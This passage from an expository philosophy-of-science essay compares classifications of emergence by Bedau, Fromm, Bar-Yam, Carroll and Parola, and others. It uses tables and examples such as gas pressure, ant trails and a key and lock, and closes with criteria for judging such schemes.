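next state = own behaviour + effects of neighbours + *σ* × (effects of the new variables).

The factor *σ* is zero when only a few particles interact, as in a physics experiment, but could differ from zero in a brain. Physicists could then test the micro theory thoroughly without ever detecting the last term. Carroll and Parola see nothing in current physics that suggests such a term, and say that anyone seriously proposing one would have to show that it is compatible with well-tested laws.

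The boundary between their Types 2 and 3 differs from the usual boundary between weak and strong emergence. They allow Type 2 to include a similar extra term that depends only on the arrangement of the particles. Electrons in a brain would then move differently from what present theory predicts, but the emergence would still be weak because no new variables appear. Chalmers would count the same discovery as strongly emergent behaviour. The two classifications also differ on experience, because Chalmers's laws of nature link each brain state to one kind of experience, whereas in Type 3 one micro state can go with several macro states.

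### Six examples in five classifications

The table places the standard examples in all four schemes and in de Haan's. A dagger marks a placement that the scheme's authors make. The other placements follow from the schemes' definitions, though they are open to some dispute.

| Example | Bedau | Fromm | Bar-Yam | Carroll and Parola | de Haan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure of a gas in a rigid box | Nominal | Ib† | 1† | 1a† | Discovery |
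| Convection cells | Nominal for when they begin | IIIa | 2, as a steady flow | 1a | Mechanistic |
| Path of a lone glider | Nominal | IIIa† | 1 | 1b† | Discovery |
| Ant trail | Weak for which branch wins | IIa† | 1 | 1a | Mechanistic |
| Market price | Nominal if a formula gives it, otherwise weak | IIa† in an ideal market, IIIa† in a real one | 2† | 2 | Reflective if traders watch it |
| Key that fits a lock | Nominal | Ia | 3† | 1a, with the lock included | Mechanistic |

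Bar-Yam lists the gas's pressure among the collective properties that Type 1 is meant to cover, but adds that some items on the list may turn out to need strong emergence. In de Haan's scheme, the gas changes category if one wall of its container is a piston, because the pressure then changes the volume whether or not anyone is observing.

The rankings disagree in several places. Bedau ranks the ants' choice between two branches above the path of a lone glider, because the only way to learn which branch wins is to follow the ants' decisions one at a time. Fromm ranks the glider above the ants. The key is at the bottom of Fromm's scheme and at the top of Bar-Yam's. A locksmith who has measured the key and the lock can predict whether the key will turn, so the key ranks low if strength means being hard to predict. But it ranks high if strength means that even a careful examination of the object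 alone would miss the property.

Bar-Yam's classification of the key as strong emergence also depends on leaving the lock outside the system. If the system includes both, as it does for Ryan, their fit is a relation between parts, much like the relations in Type 1. The key is physically the same in both cases, so "strong" here reflects a choice about what to include in the system.

### Different requirements for strong emergence

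Writers who agree that strong emergence exists may therefore agree on very little. Their requirements, with those of some writers who doubt it, are as follows:

| Author | What "strong" requires | Example | Must the parts depart from their known laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Yam | The property is missing from the parts and their interactions | Odd-number rule, key | No |
| Fromm | A new evolving system has a code of its own | Life, culture | No |
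| Boogerd and colleagues | Simpler systems do not show how the parts behave in this one | Biochemical networks | No |
| Chalmers | Nobody could deduce the property from the lower level, even in principle | Consciousness | Only if consciousness affects them |
| Wilson | The property has a power that its base lacks | Free will | Yes |
| Bedau | The whole has causal powers that the parts do not explain | None accepted | Yes |
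| Carroll and Parola, Type 3 | The micro state does not determine some macro variables | None known | Yes, in some large systems |

Evidence for the first three kinds is easy to find, but it does not support the last three. Bar-Yam presents the odd-number rule as proof that strong emergence can be scientifically meaningful, and under his definition it does prove this. A physicist can accept the proof and still deny that any whole has ever changed how its particles move. Using the word "emergence" is most harmful when a writer establishes one of the first three kinds and then draws conclusions about consciousness or free will.

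### Sorting by mechanism

Some philosophers of science would sort cases of emergence by the mechanisms that generate them instead of ranking them by strength. They use "mechanism" to mean a set of things that produce a result through what they do and how they fit together. A muscle contracts, for example, because its many fibres contract in a coordinated way. They hold that emergence requires a mechanism, because something has to produce an emergent property, whereas Broad treated emergence and mechanism as opposites.

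This approach separates the mechanism that produces a thing from the one that keeps it working. An organism, for example, grows from an egg by one set of processes and stays alive by another. The approach also helps clarify how emergence relates to self-organisation. Each molecule in a cell membrane has one end that attracts water and another that repels it, so in water the molecules form sheets by themselves. A membrane and a brick wall can both keep things out, which no single molecule or brick can do, but only the membrane is self-organised, because the wall needs a bricklayer.

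Sorting by mechanism also explains why one property can appear in very different systems. A waiter's corkscrew uses a lever that rests on the lip of the bottle, and a winged corkscrew uses gears. Both can remove a cork, so that ability does not require either specific mechanism, although each corkscrew depends on its own.

Nearly everything with parts has a mechanism, so the requirement excludes little. Its defenders accept that emergence is then common, and some add further conditions, such as a degree of independence from the parts. The approach gives no general reason to call one mechanism's result more strongly emergent than another's. It also leaves open how to treat Broad's smells. If how an experience feels has no mechanism, requiring one excludes the case philosophers care about most without addressing their arguments.

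### Accepting several concepts

Onnis (2023), in *Emergence: A pluralist approach*, argues that the variety of definitions reflects a variety in nature. She compares three cases from the literature:

| Case | What it depends on | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| A muon, a particle with no parts, decays into other particles | The muon, which no longer exists | Particles with different basic properties |
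| A person makes a free choice, in Wilson's account | The person's physical state at that moment | A power to choose that physical things lack |
| An ant colony divides its work | Continuing interactions between ants | An order that no single ant shows |

The third case comes from the philosopher Sandra Mitchell. When rain seeps into a nest, more ants take up repairs, although no ant hands out the tasks. Unlike the muon, the ants remain throughout. They also interact over time, whereas Wilson looks at what a choice depends on at one moment. All three accounts use the words "dependence" and "novelty", but in different senses.

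Onnis suggests treating emergence as the philosopher Richard Boyd treated biological kinds. Members of such a kind tend to share a cluster of features, but no single feature is essential. The cluster for emergence would include novelty, autonomy, irreducibility and causal efficacy, and others could be added. Onnis quotes Wilson's reply that "this much diversity is unhelpful" to anyone who wants to know what emergence in the world is.

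Onnis is right that no single condition fits everything that people call emergent. But a cluster of conditions, none of them required, cannot settle a disputed case, and it may group things that share little more than a name. The clearest example is the muon, which has no parts, so its decay cannot give a whole a property that its parts lack. One could say that the decay is emergent in the sense of the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who proposed the case, and that the ants' division of labour is emergent in the simple sense. This is also a form of pluralism, and it loses no information.

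### Building one science around them

In *Emergence as a science*, the entrepreneurship scholar Lichtenstein (2025) treats the variety as a reason to found a field rather than choose a theory. The field would have nine "prototypes", or contexts where emergence occurs. In the biological prototype, for example, one theory explains how an early cell took in another organism that became its source of energy. The computational prototype includes cellular automata. Each prototype can have several theories, and researchers would look for regularities within each prototype before looking for laws that hold across all of them.

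Lichtenstein gives four principles for "generative" emergence, the kind he studies in organisations. It begins when a system is out of balance, it increases what the system can do, it needs a strong container, and it is both a process and a result. The idea of a container comes from experiments on heated fluids, in which the shape and size of the vessel affect the pattern that forms. In a company, the container might be a set of clear agreements about who is responsible for what.

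The first principle can be tested, at least if researchers can measure how far a company is from balance before anything new appears. The fourth is advice about description, since no observation could count against it. Lichtenstein calls them principles and not yet laws, says that nobody has run a controlled test of the theory, and admits a bias towards cases that turn out well. The proposal also lacks an explanation of why the nine prototypes form one subject. A gas at rest violates the first principle, and assigning it to a different prototype protects the principle but leaves the two prototypes with little in common.

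### What to judge a classification by

In *Understanding Emergence*, McDonald (2009) proposes a typology to help people from different disciplines talk to one another, and sets aside the question of what emergence really is. Fuzzy types are acceptable for that purpose, and an example may loosely match several of them, but it seems reasonable to expect more precise types for research.

A scheme should let two people who know the same facts place a case in the same type. With Fromm's scheme they may not, because the type they give an ant trail depends on whether they notice its positive or its negative feedback. Bar-Yam's scheme does better once people have agreed on the boundary of the system. In every scheme, people also have to say which property of the system they are classifying.

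We should also be able to infer something from a type beyond the rule that defines it. A chemist who knows an element's column in the periodic table can predict how it will react with water. None of these schemes is that informative, but most help with some decision. If a property is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, a researcher should run the simulation and stop looking for a formula. If a fad belongs to Fromm's Type IIb, a small early push may decide the outcome, whereas a Type IIa system will probably absorb the push. Measuring the parts one at a time will never reveal a rule of Bar-Yam's Type 2. In Carroll and Parola's Type 1, an experimenter can test the macro theory on one region of the system, but that may not work in Type 2.

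Each step up in an order of strength should also be more of the same thing. Bedau's scale fails this test at the step from weak to strong, and Fromm's fails because more feedback does not always make a system harder to predict. In Bar-Yam's, a key does not have more of anything than the odd-number rule has, and it is arguably the simpler case, since the shapes of one key and one lock are enough to explain it. Carroll and Parola do not claim that any of their types is the correct one, and their numbers work better as labels than as degrees. A claim that one property is more strongly emergent than another is therefore incomplete without the respect in which it is stronger, such as being harder to derive or harder to detect in the parts. Specifying this also resolves the disagreement between the locksmith and Bar-Yam about the key.
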